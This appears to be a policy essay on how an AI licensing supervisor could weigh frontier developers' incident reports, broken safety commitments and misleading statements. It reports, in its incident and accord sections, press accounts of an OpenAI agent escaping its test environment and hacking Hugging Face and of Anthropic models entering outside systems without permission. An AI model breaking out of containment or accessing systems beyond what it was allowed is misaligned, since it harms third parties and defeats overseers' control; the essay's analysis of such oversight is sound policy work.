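| New York, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, model reports and a list of developers that have filed ownership details; anonymized incident summaries from 2028 | Incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use |
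| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | A list of developers that have filed ownership details; safety frameworks, model reports and redacted audits from 2028; anonymized incident summaries by 2029 | Incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, unredacted audits, auditors' working papers, employee reports |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 for general-purpose models | Summaries of training data | Technical documentation, incident reports, replies to information requests |

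A federal supervisor could obtain some of the confidential material. All three states let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, although California and Illinois tell them to consider trade secrets and security first. Developers may redact what they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the supervisor should ask the applicant for the originals. The supervisor shouldn't count on Illinois having a full copy of an audit, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer redact the version it shows the state.

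An incident report is good evidence that something happened and of when the company claims to have learned of it. But the company writes the report and has reason to play down the cause. A hack victim's account, a cloud provider's logs and the company's internal messages can help to check it.

The states also set a high threshold for a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would often fall outside the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June did not require actual harm. A licensing questionnaire should also cover incidents that caused no harm.

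In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's power, in force since August 2, to demand documents and fine companies for incomplete or misleading replies. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, the Commission had been receiving information from developers and holding technical talks with them for about a year. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered security, safety and copyright, but the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would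 not name the recipients.

One European case shows why a supervisor should break an accusation into parts. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, which is strong evidence that no formal report existed at that point, but added that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is less certain that the law required a report, because, as Euractiv acknowledges, the AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. If a report was required, someone would still have to show whether OpenAI knew that. "OpenAI failed to report an incident" could therefore mean that it filed no formal report, that it broke the law, or that it did so knowingly, and only the first is well established.

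### Evaluators, insiders and the press

Outside evaluators can show how a particular version of a model performed on a particular test. They depend on the developer for access, and often for payment or future work, so they may soften their criticism or never see the most worrying results. Illinois will forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and developers may not make payment depend on the findings, but a developer may still restrict note-taking and copying. The supervisor should ask the evaluator directly what it requested, what it received and what changed between the draft and the published report.

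Whistleblowers may know about a test that failed before a release, or have the message in which a manager asked someone to rewrite the result. But they may have seen only part of a decision, or have a grievance. The best checks on their accounts are dated documents and a second witness who learned of the events independently.

California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the transparency law. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

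Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, however, the danger reported must involve at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators weakened the whistleblower provisions, along with several others, before the governor signed the bill. Illinois has similar protections for employees, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section. Insiders would therefore be more likely to come forward to the supervisor in some states than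 in others.

Former staff can be freer to talk, but their knowledge goes out of date. Some still own shares in the company, while others work for a competitor. Accounts from people who left at different times and for different reasons are better evidence than several accounts from one group of friends.

Press reports are most useful as leads. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported an AI Office inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reported it but credited Euronews, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival platform, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access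 to three outside organizations. Virkkunen confirmed on the record that the AI Office had sent information requests, but her quoted remarks don't mention either incident, so a supervisor would have to confirm the link with the Commission or the companies.

### Ranking the evidence

Once the file is complete, the supervisor has to mark how far anyone has tested each item.

| Type of evidence | What it establishes |
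|---|---|
| Court finding after a contested hearing, or formal admission | The facts found or admitted, unless an appeal overturns them |
| Settlement without admission | That an authority or opponent made a claim and the company chose to end the dispute |
| Open investigation | That an authority has questions |
| Documented allegation | That a named or traceable person makes a specific claim, with some support |
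| Rumor | Nothing, though it may suggest where to look |

A settlement is hard to interpret because innocent companies also settle, to save money or avoid publicity. American federal courts generally don't allow a party to use a settlement as proof that the settled claim was valid. But the documents behind a settlement may be excellent evidence. BCCI settled in 1978 without admitting anything, while General Tire's settlement required it to publish a report containing its admissions.

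Open investigations also vary in seriousness. Constantin describes the AI Office as investigating the two developers, but an information request can be routine and is not an accusation. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Commission took a more serious step in January 2026, when it opened a formal investigation of the social network X under a different law, though even a formal investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the investigation concerned sexually explicit images connected with X's Grok tool.

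The table ranks evidence by how thoroughly someone has tested it, not by how likely it is to be true. An authentic internal email in which an executive orders staff to hide a test result is only a documented allegation until the company has had a chance to answer it, but it may be more convincing than an investigation that began with an anonymous complaint. The supervisor should move an item up the table by testing it, and shouldn't leave it near the bottom just because no court has considered it.

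### The standard of proof

Agencies and civil courts usually decide disputed facts on the preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Under this standard, a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), a mutual fund manager accused of fraud argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing evidence before it could bar him from the industry. The Supreme Court held that the preponderance standard applies in formal agency hearings unless Congress provides otherwise.

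Courts apply the same standard of proof to serious allegations as to minor ones, but they expect stronger evidence for serious ones because deliberate fraud is usually less common than carelessness. Suppose a test log is missing. Before investigating, the supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that staff lost it through carelessness and a 2% chance that somebody destroyed it to deceive officials. The odds of carelessness are 1 to 4, so raising its probability above 50% requires evidence more than four times as likely if staff were careless as if they were not. The odds of deliberate destruction are 1 to 49, so proving it requires evidence more than 49 times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false.

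A serious allegation isn't always improbable, though. If access records show that somebody deleted the log an hour after an inspector asked for it, deceit is no longer an unlikely explanation. Britain's House of Lords ruled in 2008 that there is only one civil standard of proof, and that judges should consider how probable an event was in the circumstances.

Several allegations can each fall short of the standard of proof even when at least one of them is probably true. If three independent allegations each have a 40% chance of being true, there is a 78% chance that at least one is. Refusing a license on that basis would be unfair, because a company can't defend itself against a charge that it must have done something wrong. But the supervisor should use the pattern to justify demanding documents and interviewing staff, then decide each allegation on the evidence it finds.

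### Hearing the applicant and protecting informants

Before relying on adverse material, the supervisor should send the applicant a written account of each allegation and the evidence for it, and allow time for a reply. This is fairer and improves accuracy, since the applicant may have a document that explains the alleged conduct. If the dispute is about intent, written replies are rarely enough, and the applicant should get a hearing, as the court required in the RKO case.

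Disclosure to the applicant can expose an informant. Perhaps five people at a developer know a particular test result, so removing the informant's name from a statement does little to hide who made it. The state exemptions from public-records laws keep reports from journalists and competitors, but they don't determine what an accused company may see. The Illinois exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers employee reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20.

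The Supreme Court confronted this conflict in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). An aeronautical engineer had lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements from informants he could not identify or question. The Court held that officials could not use such a procedure without explicit authority from Congress or the President. An AI licensing law should therefore specify whether the supervisor may rely on confidential testimony, and on what terms.

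The supervisor should usually use an informant's statement to find evidence that can stand without it. If an employee reports that a test failed in March, the supervisor can ask for every test record from January to June, which hides the source and produces better proof. If there is no independent evidence, the supervisor could give the company a summary of the statement and let an independent hearing officer question the informant in private. If the summary is too vague for the company to answer, the supervisor shouldn't base a finding on the statement.

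### Whose conduct belongs in the record

After proving that an employee did something wrong, a regulator must still decide whether the act counts as the company's. Under American federal criminal law, a company is generally responsible for employees who act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. English criminal law traditionally required wrongdoing by a "directing mind", usually someone on the board, although a 2023 statute extended corporate liability for economic crimes to the acts of senior managers. In licensing, the American rule would give large developers long records just because they employ many people, while the older English rule would give directors a reason to avoid learning about employees' misconduct.

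A 1995 decision of the Privy Council, an appeal court in London, suggests a better approach. Managers at an investment company called Meridian had used its funds to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company, and Meridian failed to file the notice that securities law required. It argued that its board hadn't known about the purchase. The court held that whose knowledge counts as a company's depends on the purpose of the law being applied. A duty to disclose share purchases would achieve little if a company could avoid it by keeping its board uninformed, so the knowledge of the manager who made the purchase counted as Meridian's.

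Under this approach, if a license required a developer to report dangerous test results, the knowledge of the person in charge of testing would count as the company's. A chief executive's statement about a model's safety would also count as the company's, even on a personal social media account, if readers would reasonably take it as the company's position. If an engineer stole model weights to sell them, the theft would be evidence of poor security but not of corporate dishonesty, because the engineer would be acting against the company.

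Sometimes one team knows that a model failed a test while another team, unaware of the failure, writes that it passed. The company has then made a false statement, and its internal communication is poor, but the supervisor would need more evidence to find that it lied. American courts have been reluctant to infer dishonest intent by combining what several innocent employees separately knew.

A finding of personal wrongdoing should follow an executive who changes companies, and it becomes relevant to her new employer if she has authority there over safety or dealings with officials. A finding against the old company stays with that company even if every leader has left, because it remains the same legal person, but the change of leadership may affect how much weight the finding gets. If the leaders move the staff and models into a newly formed company, the supervisor should treat the old company's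 record as the new company's too.

British financial firms must obtain references covering roughly the past six years before they appoint a senior manager. Nothing similar exists for frontier developers. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements. A private company's statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the preceding five years, but not its directors or executives. A publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%. A licensing questionnaire would need to ask for the names these statements omit.

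### When openness makes a record look worse

California's legislators found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and New York's legislators made a similar finding. Uneven reporting makes developers' records hard to compare. A developer that publishes detailed test results and admits its mistakes gives critics more to cite, while a secretive competitor may seem to have a clean record.

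If a supervisor counted each incident report against the developer that filed it, developers would have good reason to adopt the narrowest reading of their legal duty to report. The EU AI Act may leave them room to do so. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI sent. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The supervisor should therefore record how it learned of each incident, and treat the absence of a report as missing information rather than evidence of good conduct.

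A regulator can use outside inspections to estimate how many safety lapses a developer has left out of its reports. Suppose two developers have each had 20 lapses, but the first reports 16 and the second reports 4, so the first looks four times worse. Inspectors then independently find 10 lapses at each. The first developer had already reported 8 of its 10, which suggests that it reports about 80% of its lapses and has had about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20. The second had reported only 2 of its 10, which suggests a reporting rate of about 20% and a total of about 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20.

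Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It works only if the inspectors' discoveries are independent of the company's. If both mostly notice the obvious lapses, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The numbers at any one developer would also be small, so a single finding could change the estimate considerably. If the second company had reported 3 of the inspectors' 10 findings instead of 2, the estimate would fall from 20 to about 13. Such estimates are too imprecise for ranking applicants, but they can show which ones the supervisor should inspect more closely.

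## Judging broken voluntary commitments

Frontier developers have made many voluntary public promises about safety, so a supervisor reviewing an applicant's file will probably find more broken promises than court findings. These promises range from documents signed at the White House to a sentence in a blog post, and critics sometimes call any disappointment a broken promise. The supervisor therefore has to establish what the company said it would do, and whether it did it, before deciding how much a promise should count.

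### Reading the promise

The supervisor should start from a dated copy of the commitment's original text, because companies edit web pages and press summaries tend to leave out conditions. The supervisor needs to know who made the commitment, which models it covers, when it falls due and when it lapses.

Whether a developer broke a commitment can depend on which models it covered and how long it was meant to last. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the seven companies that signed in July limited the commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the threshold became each company's own most powerful model. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments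 until regulations on the same issues came into force. A developer could now argue that its promise to publish safety reports lapsed when California law began to require them.

Next, the supervisor should write down what keeping the promise would have looked like before examining what the company did. Otherwise it may adjust the standard to suit its opinion of the company. The standard should be what an informed reader would have expected at the time, since the court in the RKO case refused to let a regulator apply a stricter view to old conduct.

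Vague wording makes it hard to judge whether a company broke a voluntary commitment. In 2023 the companies promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, usually through payments known as bug bounties. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a scheme could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply. He still counted OpenAI's scheme as a failure because it excluded all problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have improved the scheme by then, or the two assessments may have interpreted the promise differently. If a commitment has two reasonable readings, the company should get the benefit of the doubt about whether it broke the promise, but no credit for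 having promised the stricter version.

The supervisor should then ask the company for its evidence and its explanation, in confidence if necessary, and record one of these outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, on time | Some evidence of reliability |
| Late performance | The company did what it promised, but after the date | Often poor organization; more serious if it released a model in the meantime |
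| Open revision | The company changed the promise before it fell due, with notice and reasons | Little about honesty, though perhaps something about priorities |
| Quiet revision | The company changed or deleted the promise without telling the people who might rely on it | A reason to doubt its candor |
| Breach | The promise fell due, and the company neither kept it nor changed it beforehand | Depends on the reason, from weak controls to bad faith |
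| Unverifiable | Nobody outside the company can tell | Nothing until the supervisor gets evidence |

Many safety promises commit a company to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The commitment applies once the model reaches that level, so a company that deletes the promise after a test shows this has broken it in substance, even if it publishes the change and explains why. To distinguish this from an open revision, the supervisor needs the dates of the internal test results as well as the date of the new policy.

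### The White House commitments of 2023

The largest study of how companies kept their safety promises covers the White House commitments. By July 2024, when Apple joined, sixteen companies had signed them, as the White House (2024) announced. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
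3. protect unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people identify AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety
7. support research on risks to society
8. use AI to address major social problems

Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the decisions, and settled the rest with their coauthors. They used only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024.

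| Overall score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their voluntary commitments, and the average was 52%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it, according to the published abstract. Weight security had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and no company met all three. Other versions of the paper give slightly different overall averages, and its results section gives 22.9% for weight security, but 52% and 17% match the individual companies'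 scores.

A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no public document proving the company had done what it promised. It doesn't show that the eleven companies with zeros had left their most valuable models unprotected. Except for the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such proof. They also had good reason to say little about weight security, because a detailed description of their defenses could help a thief. Some of the eleven did little or no model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. Apple, at the bottom of the table, had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

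The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The average score for labeling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models met the indicators automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that undermined the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

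A company's silence is better evidence of a broken promise under the sixth commitment, because that commitment was a promise to publish. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed five of the 30 indicators, including two under this commitment, which were reporting its model's limitations and the uses for which the model was suitable. Still, the researchers may have overlooked a document or read one too strictly, so OpenAI should have a chance to produce it.

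The study is most useful to a supervisor as a list of questions. The supervisor could ask each of the eleven companies for its access logs and security audits, and find out in a few weeks what the public record can't show. It should expect some disagreement about what counts as keeping a commitment. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Anthropic maintains a web page listing its commitments next to the actions it says fulfill them, which makes the claims easier to check but doesn't prove that it kept the commitments.

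The study cannot show whether signing changed any company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while those that followed in September 2023 averaged below 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fit the commitments better.

### The Seoul deadline and xAI's framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. This promise is much easier to judge than most of the White House commitments, because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published its framework.

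*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a safety policy by December 2025. Six of the original signatories are missing from the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. On that evidence, they missed the deadline by at least ten months. The supervisor should still ask each of them before recording a breach, because METR may have missed a document or decided that it didn't qualify. Inflection might reply that it no longer had a frontier model to write about because Microsoft had hired most of its staff, but that happened two months before the summit, so Inflection knew it when it signed.

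Besides publishing a document, the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of these. It concentrated on problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. Those may be the main risks for a company that sells to businesses, but this focus is hard to reconcile with what Cohere signed. Unless Cohere has a better explanation, it has kept only part of its promise.

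xAI published a draft framework in time for the French summit. The draft applied only to future models, and the company said it planned to release a revised version within three months. It published the finished framework in August 2025, about three months late. In July, between the missed date and the publication, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model. An adviser to the company replied to critics that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results at the time of release.

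xAI's delay was late performance of the more serious kind, because it left outsiders with no finished policy against which to judge a major release. A company could fairly say that a plan is weaker than a promise, but xAI chose the date itself. The finished framework also has a passage, quoted by METR, describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". That wording doesn't commit xAI to using them, so it wouldn't break a promise if it didn't. But the framework relies more than most on numerical test scores, so a supervisor could check fairly easily whether xAI had kept the commitments it does make.

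### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety report 22 days later, on April 16. It published a longer one later that month. Critics said Google had broken its promise to the White House to report on significant new models when it released them to the public. In August, a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments too.

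Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model before release, and that it had always intended to publish a report when the model became generally available. It also said it was meeting the Seoul commitments.

The dispute is about whether an experimental release counts as a public one. Google let ordinary users try the model within days, and a safety report is meant to inform people before they rely on a model, so an informed reader would probably have expected the report in March. But neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text set a deadline for reports on individual models. The fairest entry is that Google met its commitment about three weeks late, with a note that it had an arguable defense. The delay would be more serious if the supervisor found that Google had used the word "experimental" to postpone reports on several successive models.

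### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and the company dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised share, citing about half a dozen people who knew its work.

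OpenAI later told a group of senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, over several years. That reading is possible, but the announcement introduced the team and the computing power together. Most readers in 2023 would have thought OpenAI was reserving that computing power for research on superintelligence, so the supervisor shouldn't count routine work, such as filtering harmful chatbot answers, toward the promise.

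The exact wording helps OpenAI in other ways. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its total has grown enormously since then. If the total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would now be 2% of it. The promise also runs for four years, until July 2027, so a low allocation in the first ten months would have been a bad sign but could not by itself have broken it.

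Outsiders cannot yet verify whether OpenAI kept its promise to devote computing power to research on superintelligence. Former employees have made a documented allegation that it did not, and OpenAI disputes their reading of the promise. The company's records of who used its computers could settle most of the question. A supervisor could ask how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it had since gone to that research, and whether the company had set the rest aside.

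### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and the revisions fall into different categories.

When Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had not fully complied with the old one. Among other lapses, it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the lapses had posed minimal risk, and the new version allowed more time between tests. A supervisor should give the delay very little weight, because Anthropic completed the tests and reported the delay itself.

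A revision in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's published revision history, but eight days gave outsiders little time to object. The supervisor would want to know whether Anthropic had been able to meet the older standard, because if it hadn't, it changed the promise because it was about to break it.

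In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its general promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell short. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would keep going and the world would be no safer.

That is an open revision, since the company announced it and gave reasons. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey, including Anthropic's, provide for updates, so changing the text wasn't a breach in itself. But the company could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, when it won a good deal of trust by making the promise. The supervisor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is candid about changing its mind, and also that it may abandon a burdensome promise when competition becomes intense. The second conclusion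 matters for a license and is a reason to make important safeguards binding conditions.

### The accord of September 2026

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

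- internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behavior
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the accord would therefore face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine. If it falsely told the public that it was complying, it would also have made a misleading statement, which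 is a separate and usually more serious matter.

A future licensing supervisor could still count a breach as part of the company's record if it could identify one. The board committee is the easiest part to check, because company documents will show whether it exists and who sits on it. The outside assessment is harder to check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry one out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm for a narrow review of controls the firm had helped design, another could pay for a thorough examination, and both could say they had complied. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Still, a company that has hired no outside auditor by the White House's December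 31 deadline will clearly have missed it.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into or access other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents came before the signing, so none of them can be a breach. If a similar incident happens after it, it would be more sensible to ask whether the company had serious controls in place and fixed the weakness promptly than to read "ensure" literally. The literal reading would turn every disclosed incident into a broken promise and so discourage disclosure.

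The accord repeats several weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises specify what evidence would show completion, suit each company's role, and let the public verify the results. Under the accord, the findings go to a board committee, so the public may never see them. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as companies whose main product is a frontier model. A supervisor that wants to use the accord later should write to all six companies now, or ask CAISI to do so, and have each one state what it intends to do and by when.

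### Would companies stop making promises?

The main objection to counting broken promises is that lawyers would then advise companies to promise nothing. Suppose one developer made ten safety promises and kept eight, while another made none. A supervisor that counts only breaches would record two for the first developer and none for the second, although the first has probably done more for safety.

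If regulators penalize broken commitments, companies are perhaps more likely to make vaguer promises than to make none. They want the trust of customers, staff and officials, and a framework full of words like "may" can win some of that trust without committing them to anything they could break. Laws like California's require large developers to have a safety framework but let them decide most of what it says, so a company that fears penalties has a reason to write a vague one.

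How strong this effect is depends on what the supervisor gives for kept promises as well as what it takes away for broken ones. Suppose it adds one point to a company's record for each promise kept and subtracts three for each one broken. If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that it will break a promise, making the promise improves its expected record only if

1 × (1 − p) > 3 × p, which means p < 25%.

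The company would then avoid promises that it expects to break more than a quarter of the time. That seems good, since nobody benefits much from promises that companies don't expect to keep. But if the supervisor only punishes broken promises and gives no credit for kept ones, making a promise can never improve the company's record, and the objection applies in full.

One reply is to compare the company with others that promised nothing. Suppose two developers each release a model without outside testing, and only one had promised such testing. The supervisor should hold the missing test against both. The company that made the promise has also broken its word, which is relevant to whether it would keep the conditions of a license. But its silent competitor no longer looks better on safety and has given the supervisor no evidence of its own reliability. This removes most, but not all, of the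 advantage of silence. Little research is available to guide the comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed.

Giving credit for notice and reasons makes it easier for companies to correct promises that turn out to be mistakes. A company that wrote a test into its framework in 2023 may have found by 2025 that the test measured nothing useful, and it should be able to replace that test. In the example above, suppose that the company always knows in time when it can't keep a promise, and that it loses half a point instead of three for revising one openly. Making the promise then raises its expected score whenever the chance of having to revise it is below about 67%. Companies would promise more, but they would half expect to drop some of the extra promises. They might also announce a revision just before a promise became expensive to keep. The supervisor can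 limit this by giving full credit only for revisions made well in advance, say 90 days, and only for models that the company has not yet begun to train.

Another possible limit is to count only promises that others relied on. If researchers joined OpenAI because of the computing power it had promised, or if Congress held back from legislating because companies had promised to test their own models, breaking the promise did some harm. Under this limit, companies would not be penalized for ambitious remarks that nobody took seriously. But reliance is hard to prove, especially for a legislature, whose members act for many reasons. The limit would also perversely excuse a company whose reputation was so poor that nobody believed its promises. Reliance is better used to decide how serious a breach was than whether it counts.

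## Misleading statements to regulators and the public

A developer that admits skipping a promised safety test has broken its word. If it instead tells officials that it ran the test, it has also made a false statement, and they have reason to doubt its other reports. But a false statement can result from a software fault as well as a decision to lie, so the supervisor has to find out what the developer knew when it made the statement.

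### From honest error to deliberate falsehood

Suppose a developer incorrectly reports that its new model passed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. How much this should count against the developer depends on why the report was wrong.

| Degree of fault | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The scoring software had a fault that reasonable checks missed | Little about honesty or competence |
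| Carelessness | Half the questions never ran, and nobody read the log that showed this | Weak controls, so other results may be wrong too |
| Misleading omission | The model failed twice before it passed, and the company knowingly reported only the pass | Willingness to let officials believe something untrue |
| Deliberate falsehood | The model failed, and the company reported a pass | Its reports need independent checking |

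An omission belongs in the third row only if the company knew what it was leaving out. If the employee who wrote the report didn't know about the failed runs, the company was careless. A deliberate omission can do as much damage as a lie, as RKO's silence before the FCC showed, but it is harder to judge because every summary leaves something out. A company that suspects its statement is false but avoids checking is worse than careless, and American courts often treat such recklessness much like intent.

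The supervisor should disregard false statements that are not material, meaning those that could not have changed its decision. The size of an error is a poor guide to materiality. For example, reporting a score of 49% as 48% is trivial unless the developer's safety framework requires new safeguards at 49%.

A lie to the supervisor usually counts more against a developer than exaggeration in public. The supervisor may allow a release because of what the developer says, often with little other information. The public hears a company's claims alongside those of rivals and critics, and most people discount advertising. The difference shrinks when a public statement is specific and concerns safety. Officials and business customers read developers' safety reports, so a false test result in one should count nearly as much as one in a private letter to the supervisor.

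A statement can also be true when the company makes it and become false later. If a developer says in March that nobody has got past its safeguards, learns in April that somebody has, and says nothing, it is choosing to leave the statement uncorrected. The supervisor should record when the company made the statement, when it learned the truth and when it told the people who might have relied on it. The correction should reach the same audience as the statement, so a line deep in a later report would not be enough to correct an answer to a Senate committee.

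### Forecasts, opinions and lobbying

A forecast is misleading if the company didn't believe it or already had results that undermined it. Turning out wrong doesn't make it a false statement of fact. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in Omnicare, a 2015 case about share-offering documents, that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about its basis that they would expect to know. A developer that writes "we believe this model is safe" implies that someone has tested the model.

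A series of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. If a developer puts the chance of a serious safeguard failure at 10% for each of ten models, and five fail, either its method is poor or it isn't reporting what it believes. If the forecasts were accurate and the failures independent, five or more models would fail in only about one in 600 such series. The supervisor would still need the developer's internal estimates to tell bad forecasting from dishonesty.

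Arguing against a law is not a misstatement. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed California's first frontier AI bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the later law, SB 53. This change of position doesn't show that the company's earlier arguments were insincere. But if a lobbyist gives legislators an invented cost estimate, the supervisor should treat it as a false statement of fact.

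### What the law forbids

SB 53 is the law closest to the concerns of a frontier license. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits any frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

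Both bans exempt statements that the company made honestly and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption therefore covers reasonable mistakes, but a developer that sincerely repeated a figure it should have checked could still be liable.

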